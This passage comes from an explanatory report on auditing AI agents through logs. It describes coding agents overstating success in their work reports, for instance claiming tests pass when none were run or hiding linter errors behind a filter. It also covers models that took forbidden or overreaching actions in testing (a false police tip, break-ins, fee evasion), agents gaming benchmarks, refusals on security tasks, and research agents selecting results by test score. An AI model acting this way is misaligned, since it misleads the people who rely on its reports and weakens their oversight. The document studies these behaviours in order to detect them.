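None of the three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by EU product legislation. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that summarises interviews with former customers would probably not count as high-risk.

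The Act does require reasons in one place outside the logging rules. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out people's right to ask for an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the deployer could write this explanation after the person complains, so it may be what Kaplan called reconstructed logic. An auditor would want to compare it with records from when the decision was made.

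Non-binding guidance on AI agents from an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces should include how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Such logs would be much closer to Lincoln and Guba's process notes than anything in Article 12. The guidance also advises deployers to protect logs from tampering.

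A record of rejected plans could be valuable. If the agent in the customer analysis had considered reporting "poor value" separately and decided against it, the auditor would learn of the alternative without having to find the file edit. But the software can log a rejected plan only if the model writes it down. The influence of retrieved information is even harder to log because the software cannot observe it. The log would contain the model's own account of that influence, and a signature would prove only that nobody had changed the account since it was signed.

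Bindschaedler and colleagues, by contrast, excluded reasoning text from their recorder, which keeps the action the model proposed. They argue that reasoning text varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. This design is sensible for a dispute about who authorised an email, but it leaves out much of what Lincoln and Guba wanted to know about the inquirer. Instead of reasoning text, designers could add a field for the agent's counting rule, which an auditor can test against the transcripts.

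### Following the rules and reaching a warranted conclusion

Suppose the company repeats the customer analysis with the best of these designs, in which an outside recorder signs and anchors every entry. The company also requires the agent to open every transcript before it reports a total and to record a reason before it changes a label. The original run would have broken both rules, since the agent skipped six transcripts and gave no reason for the merge. This design is an improvement because a program could have caught both faults before anyone read the report.

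In the new run, the agent opens all forty transcripts, records that it is merging "poor value" into "price" "for clarity", and makes the change. The auditor can now fill in all five parts of the verdict. The action is the merge, the context is the fortieth transcript and the recorded reason, the result is "comply", the chain of responsibility runs from the agent back to the employee who requested the analysis, and the record has level 3 protection. The report still wrongly counts the customer who wanted a working export function as having left over price.

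The company could add a rule that the agent may report a cause only if the transcripts support it. This rule would be "semantic" rather than structural, and Nian and colleagues leave semantic rules as an open problem. Their example, a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer, looks easier to judge than the cause of a cancellation. A second model could decide whether each transcript supports the reported cause, but its answer would be another interpretation for the auditor to check.

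These designs therefore test whether an agent's actions followed stated rules, not whether its conclusion is warranted. An agent can follow every rule and still misread the interviews, and a verdict of "violate" for skipping a required approval would be little evidence that an agent was wrong about why the customers left.

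## How agents' reports differ from their logs in everyday use

A tamper-evident log is useful only if somebody reads it, and people who work with coding agents mostly read the agent's final message. A developer hands over a task, later reads in that message that the bug is fixed and the tests pass, and moves on. Two studies from late 2026 compared such messages with the agents' logs.

Both studies used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The developers had chosen to record their sessions, and about 83 per cent of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because the studies share their data, they do not independently confirm each other. Neither covers agents that do work other than coding.

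### Three measures of a report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the plan, the log and the self-report in each session. They first sorted the steps in all three records into six types: reading, writing, executing (such as running a test), using the network, organising the work, and other. The following invented session shows how their measures work.

| Record | Content | Types of step |
|---|---|---|
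| Plan | Read the settings file, update the code, run the tests | read, write, execute |
| Log | Opens the settings, the code and the test file, edits the code, opens the code again | read, read, read, write, read |
| Report | "I read the settings, updated the code and ran the tests." | read, write, execute |

*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. If the log contains *n* actions and the claims match *m* of them,

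Om = 1 − *m*/*n*

The first two claims match one action each and the claim about the tests matches nothing, so omission is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

*Recoverability* measures how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report, asked it to list the types of action the report implied, and compared this list with the log. The score is

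F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*)

where *p* is the share of listed actions that match the log and *r* is the share of the log that the list covers. In the invented session the model would list read, write and execute. Two of the three match, and they cover two of the five logged actions, so the score is 0.5.

The *repair index* compares the report's resemblance to the plan with its resemblance to the log. LCS(*R*, *X*) is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in the report *R* and another record *X*, with gaps allowed. Dividing by the number of steps in the report gives

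C(*R*, *X*) = LCS(*R*, *X*)/|*R*|

Rep = C(*R*, *P*) − C(*R*, *L*)

where *P* is the plan and *L* is the log. The plan contains all three reported steps but the log contains only two, so the index is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan.

If the agent had dropped the false claim and written only "I read the settings and updated the code," the repair index would fall to zero but omission would still be 0.6, so a true report can leave out as much as a false one.

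### Why a summary should leave things out

Across the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, the reports referred to an average of 9.4 per cent of the actions. The figure is low mostly because the reports are short relative to the logs. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. Even an honest four-claim report on 59 actions can therefore refer to no more than 7 per cent of them.

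The omission score does not measure whether the missing information would change the reader's decision, which is what matters. In the analysis of forty customers, the sentence "I read 34 of the 40 transcripts" would match one action and leave the other 33 unmentioned, yet it would have been one of the most useful things the agent could have told the company. Disclosing the merge of "poor value" into "price" would also have hardly changed the score, because the merge was a single edit.

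The average recoverability score was 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. The share is probably smaller in a typical session, because a reader who correctly listed 7 of 59 actions, and nothing else, would score 0.21. A reader could also score perfectly without knowing which files the agent had opened, because the measure counts only types of action.

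Sparse reports were a weak sign of problems. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an auditor who checked only the sessions with the shortest reports would miss most of the problems.

### Reports on abandoned plans

Agents dropped an average of 28 per cent of their planned steps, and those that departed further from their plans were no more likely to have their code corrected later. This supports checking departures from the plan without assuming they are faults.

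The reports did differ, though. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured divergence, or how far the agent departed from its plan, as

Div = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*)/|*P*|

which is 0.33 in the invented session. Among 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55. When agents followed their plans, their reports tended to be closer to the log. When they abandoned most of the plan, their reports tended to be closer to the plan.

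Part of this trend follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and the repair index cannot be positive. As divergence grows, the index can reach higher values. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked that the lengths of the three records do not explain the trend, but that check does not address this effect of the formulas. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the trend remains when the report is unrelated to the work.

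A positive index in a particular session is still informative, because it means that the report's sequence of steps matches the agent's stated plan more closely than its actions. The agent need not have intended to mislead, since it might have used the plan as an outline when summarising a long session.

### A model that sided with the agent

None of these measures counts false claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count them by checking each claim against the log. They used simple rules to classify many of the claims that named a file or a command, and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge the claims that the rules could not classify. They found no support in the log for 35.3 per cent of claims.

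The researchers then hand-coded 99 of the claims that the model had judged, without seeing its verdicts. They found support for 36 claims, while the model had found support for 66. The researchers and the model agreed on 55 claims, compared with about 45 expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researchers rejected.

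Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3 per cent, although they think the true rate is higher because the model's verdicts favoured the agent. The hand-coded result, 63 unsupported claims out of 99, is not a usable rate either, because the sample contained only claims that the rules could not classify and the researchers had balanced it across the model's verdicts.

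A company that asked one model to check another's report would usually have no hand coding to compare the verdicts with, so it could not tell that they were this lenient.

One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files for text without ever running a test. Another reported "Created PR #117" (a pull request, which proposes changes to a project) when it had only inspected some automated checks and read some files. If the log is complete, the second claim is false, while the first could still be true even though the agent had no basis for it. About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as passing tests or a fixed bug, which a log of actions often can't confirm.

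### Claims that agents took back

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) relied on people to compare agents' claims with records. They call a claim "unfaithful" if it is a false or unsupported statement about the agent's own actions and results. For reasoning text, faithfulness instead concerns whether the stated reasons match what produced the behaviour.

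The researchers began with 395 claims that an agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. An admission alone is weak evidence, but the researchers also checked the claims against the session records. They could classify 339 of them.

| Type | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
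| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending to-do items when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blames one audio component for a silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent says a fix is in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some claims belong to more than one type.

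Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. In another session, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that normally loads it. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

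This agent had taken every step it reported, but it wrongly drew a conclusion about the real program from a test on a stand-in. Lincoln and Guba asked auditors to look for unwarranted conclusions of this kind. The log is a great help because it shows exactly what the test covered, but the auditor still has to realise that passing the test proves little about the real program.

Yang and colleagues could not settle the other 56 disputed claims, about 14 per cent, because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work. This happens when, for example, the records lack code, images or information about a running program. In all 56 cases the user had objected and the agent had conceded, but the log was not enough to identify what had been wrong.

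In one of the classified cases, the agent created such a gap itself. It ran a program that checks code for errors, but filtered the output to keep only lines containing the word "Checked." It then reported "All clean." The log contains the filtered output, which shows how many files the program checked and that it applied no fixes. The filter would have removed any error messages before the software recorded the result, and a later check found a formatting error. The log could include every tool call and still fail the first of the seven requirements, complete raw data.

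Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time. Some cases took much longer, which raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These times don't include the time the user spent reading the replies and working out what to ask next.

### How many reports contained such claims

Users challenge only what they notice, so disputed claims can't be used to measure how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues therefore took a separate random sample of sessions, which yielded 435 work reports. One researcher annotated each report against the records and another verified the annotations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent) and two or more in 100 of those.

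This figure is close to the failed adjudicator's 35.3 per cent, but it does not make that result reliable, because it is a share of reports, not of claims. The share of unfaithful claims in Yang and colleagues' sample was lower. The scores they published for their detector imply that annotators judged roughly one in five of the claims they could settle to be unfaithful.

The two studies also used different standards. In their hand coding, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether any logged action supported the agent's claim. Yang and colleagues required evidence against the claim, or an assertion that went beyond what the records established, and did not treat a missing test as enough on its own. If an agent wrote that it had fixed a bug but never tested the fix, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich might reject the claim while Yang and colleagues left it unresolved.

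The 37 per cent figure could be too low even for these developers. When the annotators could not settle a report's doubtful claims, the report counts as having no unfaithful claim, and sessions that developers abandoned in frustration may have left no log. However, newer models may report more accurately than the ones in this collection. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all coding agents. The figure is still high enough to make routine checking worthwhile, because developers who check only reports that look suspicious will rarely check one that accompanies 225 passing tests.

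### Automating the comparison

Yang and colleagues also built a detector called FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Given a report and the relevant records from before the agent wrote it, the detector picks out the claims that can be checked and looks for the four types of problem. It returns a verdict on each claim, with the evidence and a reason. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

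They scored both methods by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims so that both groups count equally. FaithDetector scored 93.06 per cent and the simple request 80.42 per cent. FaithDetector found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 per cent for the simple request. Of the claims it flagged, 91 per cent were unfaithful, compared with 79 per cent for the simple request. These rates imply that FaithDetector missed roughly 60 unfaithful claims and raised roughly 40 false alarms among the 2,356 claims in the test.

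FaithDetector did far better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did as an adjudicator, but the two tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause. FaithDetector used a newer model and could examine much more of the record. Haiku also received only the claims that simple rules could not classify, which were presumably harder. Before relying on a model for this work, a user would have to validate that model on their own agents' reports.

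The scores also measure agreement with the annotators, who may have made some of the same mistakes as the detector. Some disagreements have no obvious right answer. For example, one agent reported that installing some packages had generated a file. The annotators accepted the claim because the file had not existed before, the installation had succeeded, and such installations normally create it. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

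### Recorded actions that went unread

The developers in SWE-chat could object when something looked wrong, but automated tests often run without anyone watching. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed four kinds of action that its Claude models had taken in such tests and in the company's own work, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

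According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report that quotes the company's account, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

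The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms in general. A program could have checked the log for logins and purchases and found nothing wrong. Nian and colleagues' framework leaves open the semantic question of whether a false tip in a murder case counts as "destructive".

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model submitted it. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports whether a person or a program found it. Accounts differ on whether the company told the police on 7 or 8 October. Fortune reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Two organisations had held a record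 of the tip for more than two months, and apparently nobody at either had noticed it.

The log therefore recorded enough to reveal the action, and the delay came from reviewing it. Anthropic's search for more serious incidents earlier that summer shows how hard it is to review logs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that some Anthropic models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

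Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The researcher in the Utrecht audit also discovered problems while preparing records for somebody else to read.

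Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Reading them at one minute each would take a person more than 75 working years. A model therefore has to do most of the reading, so a person should check a sample of its verdicts by hand, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did.

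The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Even if it included that transcript, it might not have drawn attention to the false tip, because the run was supposed to visit websites, which made signs of internet access normal, and because Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins. A monitor described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* has the same limitation. It blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment or use unexpected internet access and alerts a person, but filling in a form on a page that the model was told to visit is not an escape attempt or unexpected internet access.

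Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the actions it described in October when tested. That is encouraging, but the company already knew what those actions looked like. It has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works, which is probably the more reliable protection for now.

Another of the October cases shows why the log matters even when the answer is correct. An Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. The model obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search a database without paying the required fee. The figures it retrieved could have been accurate, and the researcher's conclusions could have followed from them. An auditor checking confirmability might then pass the study. An auditor checking dependability should object to how the model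 got the data, but would have no reason to ask about it after seeing only the final figures.

### Mistakes that nothing brings to light

Both session studies examined what agents wrote about their work, but an agent can accurately describe work it did badly. Many of the 273 reports in which Yang and colleagues' annotators found no unfaithful claim may describe such work.

In the customer analysis, an annotator would probably have objected to "22 of the 40 customers", because the agent had opened only 34 transcripts. But if the agent had opened all 40 before merging the labels, its total would have matched the log, and the annotator could have marked the claim as faithful without reading any interviews.

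Some mistakes are unusually easy to notice in coding. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that it had repaired a database, but the same errors came back when the user restarted the server. When an agent misreads an interview, no such errors appear. The company might lower its prices and keep losing customers for months without tracing the losses to one edit in a file. Neither the published audits nor sessions such as those in SWE-chat can show how often mistakes escape notice, so some researchers plant errors and count how many the auditors find.

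## What log analysis adds to agent evaluations

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a grader, usually a program that compares the agent's result with a known answer. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes, which doesn't show why it passed or failed each one. An agent may fail because it lacks the skill or because a tool it needed was missing, and it may pass because it did the work or because it came across the answer.

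Kirgis and colleagues therefore argue that credible evaluation requires log analysis, which they define as "the systematic tracking and analysis of the inputs, execution, and outputs" of an agent.

### Passes and fails that mislead

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of agents that found the answer without doing the work being tested. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research by running its code. One task was to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting script and never ran the scripts. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the explanatory comments. A pass on either task is poor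 evidence that the agent can reproduce a study or repair a bug.

Scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which installing missing Python packages alone raised performance by 10 per cent. CORE-Bench had faults that raised scores, but its grader also accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and so underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17 per cent.

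Kirgis and colleagues' own case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer under a written airline policy. They evaluated 13 models by pass^5, the probability that an agent passes a task five times out of five. If an agent passed a task in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^5 = C(*c*, 5)/C(*n*, 5)

where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs out of *n*. An agent that passes 9 runs out of 10 scores 126/252, or 0.5.

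The researchers first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. Two language models then compared logs with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

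These averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks, so half of the benchmark hardly distinguished good agents from bad ones. But 40 per cent may not be the right score either. The instructions to the two models covered only failed runs, so the models could not find tasks that are too easy to pass. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) explains that such tasks exist because the benchmark's rule passes an agent that leaves the database unchanged when the correct solution only looks things up.

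GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but the logs showed that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often.

### The grader needs a log too

Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision. Liu's audit of the same airline benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking run from Princeton, gives a good reason for this. On 41 of the 50 tasks, HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points lower than a scaffold written for the benchmark, across nine models. A reader might conclude that making an agent general-purpose reduces its accuracy.

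The benchmark grades a conversation only when it formally ends. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit without formally ending the conversation, and the software recorded a zero. The grader therefore examined only 51 per cent of its conversations, compared with 98 per cent for the specialised scaffold. When Liu graded the rest, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass without changing anything, so the tie is weak evidence of equal skill. But in 23 of the ungraded conversations, the agent had made the required change to the database and still received a zero.

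Liu also found a fault in the logs. To work out the correct final state of the database, the grader replays the reference solution in the agent's environment, and the software adds those steps to its record of the agent's actions. This had happened in 68 per cent of 2,334 records. In 58 of them the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the complete correct sequence. An auditor who trusts the executed log because the agent did not write it would credit the agent with the grader's work, and a hash chain would have preserved the error without revealing it.

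HAL's maintainers confirmed these findings within five weeks and added warnings to the website. The archived logs and scores remain as they were.

### Seven steps and forty security puzzles

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for analyzing logs. Its example uses Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string.

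1. *Define the purpose.* The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the scores from ten runs of the benchmark, or 400 attempts.
2. *Prepare the logs.* They put the logs in a database and removed empty and incomplete runs.
3. *Explore.* The scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some logs by hand. Some agents had described a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed refusals in other wording.
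4. *Refine the question.* A general question about trust became a specific one about refusals.
5. *Build a scanner.* A scanner is any automated method for finding a pattern in logs. Here a language model read each log and chose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) or critical refusal (it never attempts the task).
6. *Validate the scanner.* A researcher labelled a sample by hand and compared the labels with the scanner's. On whether a refusal had occurred, the scanner's F1 score was 0.998, and 99 per cent of its four-way labels were correct.
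7. *Use the results.* The researchers counted refusals by model. They could also rerun the attempts in which an agent had refused.

The researchers noticed that some agents gave up, claiming the puzzle was unsolvable or the test environment had problems. Despite the near-perfect validation, they widened the "indirect refusal" category to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable, and ran the scanner again.

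An F1 score of 0.998 means that the scanner and the researcher agreed almost completely about which logs contained a refusal, but not that their definition of refusal was right. The new definition is debatable because an agent that calls a puzzle unsolvable may be right. If the environment was broken, the scanner would now count the failure as a refusal, although the analysis was supposed to distinguish refusals from broken environments. Someone would have to check whether the puzzle could be solved in that environment. The change resembles the customer agent's merging of "poor value" into "price", except that the researchers recorded what they changed and why.

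Some other details of the example are harder to reconcile. It first describes 400 attempts at 40 puzzles, then a database of 1,247 transcripts from 15 puzzles. The researchers decided to validate on a quarter of their data, which would be 100 or about 312 transcripts depending on which total is used, but they report using 400. They name GPT-5 as the scanner's model and then give the results for Claude Sonnet 4. These discrepancies hardly matter in a tutorial meant to teach a method, but in an evaluation that informed a decision to release a model, they would prevent a second auditor from telling which logs the 0.998 refers to.

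### The analyst's judgments

Analysts who classify logs do much the same work as the school researcher with a file of interviews. They choose categories, decide which passages belong in them and settle doubtful cases. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply grounded theory, a qualitative research method, to agent logs. Their software, AutoTraceGT, uses language models to label incidents in the logs and group the labels into categories until new logs add few new categories. It attaches a quotation to each label and records every decision to add, merge, split or flag a category. They still advise treating its categories as hypotheses for people to review.

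Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of benchmark fault and compared the scanners' verdicts with human reviewers' grades. F1 scores ranged from 0.74 for tasks that an agent could pass by guessing to 0.14 for broken tools. One difficulty was that CORE-Bench leaves out Python packages because installing them is part of the task. Whether an error message is evidence of a broken environment or a weak agent can therefore depend on what the benchmark is meant to test.

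The reviewers often disagreed, with good reasons on both sides, and settled ambiguous cases by consensus. In the final test they could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their grades towards the scanners' verdicts. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports high agreement between two human annotators, with kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, but both had started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a better procedure. The researchers froze their codebook before the final coding, hid the earlier labels from a second annotator, and reported agreement between people separately from agreement with a model.

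Annotators tend to agree least on the most interpretive questions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of coding sessions, two people gave the same label 78 per cent of the time overall, but only 65 per cent when labelling the cause of a problem.

Kirgis and colleagues compared their own judgments about the airline tasks with those of a team at Amazon and two language models. Any two of these four sets of judgments agreed on between 70 and 82 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, while the researchers flagged 25, so a score corrected for faulty tasks depends partly on who identifies them.

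### How validation compares with a confirmability audit

The pipeline covers some of what a confirmability auditor checks, namely units, categories, triangulation and whether the conclusions can be documented. Dubois and colleagues recommend making a scanner cite the passages behind its verdict, much as an auditor checks units against the original notes, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the logs. They also suggest comparing several models and detection methods, which is a form of triangulation.

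Validation measures only whether the scanner applies a category as a person would, while Lincoln and Guba's auditor also considers whether the category is appropriate. In the Cybench example, the researcher who worked with the categories also supplied the correct labels, reasoning that refusal is fairly objective. For subjective features, Dubois and colleagues recommend several raters, who ideally don't know the scanner's output or the expected result. An outsider would have helped here because "indirect refusal" turned out to need interpretation.

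Kirgis and colleagues tell analysts to decide first what the analysis has to establish, because some claims need more evidence than others. A few confirmed incidents are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, but not that shortcuts inflated a score, since the shortcuts may have occurred mostly in runs that failed anyway. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, for example, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) confirmed incidents of leaked answers or similar contamination in four of the nine HAL configurations they examined, but they do not conclude that any score was inflated.

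### Records for a second auditor

An analyst who makes these judgments needs an audit trail too. The following records would let a second auditor check the analysis.

| Record | What a second auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| The question as first asked and as refined | See whether the analyst changed it to suit the results |
| All the logs, including excluded runs, with the source of each entry | Recount the cases and separate the grader's actions from the agent's |
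| The grader's input, rubric, decision and software version | Find attempts that nobody graded |
| Every version of the categories, with dates and reasons | Test how a change such as the wider "indirect refusal" affected the counts |
| Each person's labels before discussion, and what that person had seen | Measure disagreement and find the doubtful cases |
| The scanner's model, prompts and raw answers | Compare its verdicts with the logs without running it again |
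| Later corrections | Avoid repeating a known error |

Corrections matter because auditors make mistakes too. In the first count, Liu assumed that the grader's actions always came at the end of a record, and missed 73 conversations where they were in the middle. Liu posted a correction and recommends storing such notices inside the archive, since a warning on a website does not reach someone who has already downloaded the logs.

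One objection is that this leads to an infinite regress of evaluators evaluating evaluators. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. It is easier, but models can still get it wrong, as when one judging coding agents' claims wrongly accepted them. For practical purposes, the regress can stop when a person reads a sample of the cited passages and finds that they support the labels. The records in the table make this possible with reasonable effort.

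### Valid scores and justified conclusions

Log analysis of this kind tests whether a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure, which is a separate question from whether the agent's conclusion is justified. In the CORE-Bench case, the agent's answer was justified because the plotting script was excellent evidence for the labels of the two lines. The score was still misleading, because the benchmark was meant to test whether the agent could reproduce the study.

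The opposite can happen too. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from agents doing open-ended research, such as speeding up the training of a small language model or improving a chip design. For some runs, the benchmark had recorded the true result of every experiment, so the researchers could check the agents' claims against those results. Results that agents called improvements had beaten the run's previous best only 16 per cent of the time in the training task and 29 per cent in chip design. Some agents may have meant an improvement on a weaker earlier attempt, in which case the test was too strict.

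In the training task, though, repeating an experiment unchanged altered the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did, so many apparent improvements were probably noise. Of the task's 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that was not real. The benchmark could still have measured the final training speed correctly, in which case its score would be valid but much of what the agent had concluded about why its method worked would be unsupported.

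## Experiments in which auditors look for errors with and without logs

Two groups have measured how much logs help auditors find known errors in research done by AI systems. Logs helped in both cases, but how much they helped depended heavily on the kind of error.

### Two automated researchers and an invented task

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results. Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the models' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to build a program that learns the rule from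 labelled rows.

They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only the most flattering measure, and using test scores to choose which experiment to report. The evidence was clearest for the last fault. Machine-learning researchers normally train a program on one part of the data, compare versions on a second part (the validation set), and use a third part (the test set) once, at the end. If they choose the winner by its test score, that score will tend to be too high, because it is partly due to luck.

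Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

| Experiment chosen, in 200 trials per condition | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
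|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist v2: best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist v2: worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A careful researcher might also hesitate over an experiment with excellent validation results and a terrible test score, but should investigate and report the discrepancy rather than select a different experiment. Someone who reads only the paper sees the selected experiment and cannot learn about the other four.

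The results for the other faults were mixed. The share of benchmarks that The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group rose from 18 to 47 per cent when it could see earlier methods' scores, which were higher on the easier benchmarks. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were. Its choice of measure also depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures. Neither system seemed to choose measures because they made its results look better.

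To check for leakage, meaning that a system had trained on the test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels, which should have limited accuracy to about 80 or 70 per cent. They found no sign of leakage in either system. Yet The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent accuracy in three runs, because it had replaced the data with its own or used only a subset. The systems' papers did not always disclose such changes.

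### The auditor with the paper and with the records

For each fault, Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to audit 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

The auditor's answers were correct 51 per cent of the time with the paper alone, about what it would have scored by guessing, and 74 per cent of the time with the logs and code. With full records, it flagged about 78 of 100 faulty projects and 30 of 100 sound ones. Its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was therefore 78/108, or 0.72, and its recall (the share of faulty projects that it flagged) was 0.78. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.48 with the paper alone to 0.75 with the logs and code.

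An auditor who flagged every project without reading any would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.75 is only 0.08 higher.

| Fault | F1, paper alone | F1, with logs and code | Faulty projects flagged, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 0.61 | 0.76 | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 0.46 | 0.81 | 83% | 22% |
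| Flattering measure | 0.45 | 0.74 | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 0.41 | 0.69 | 67% | 27% |

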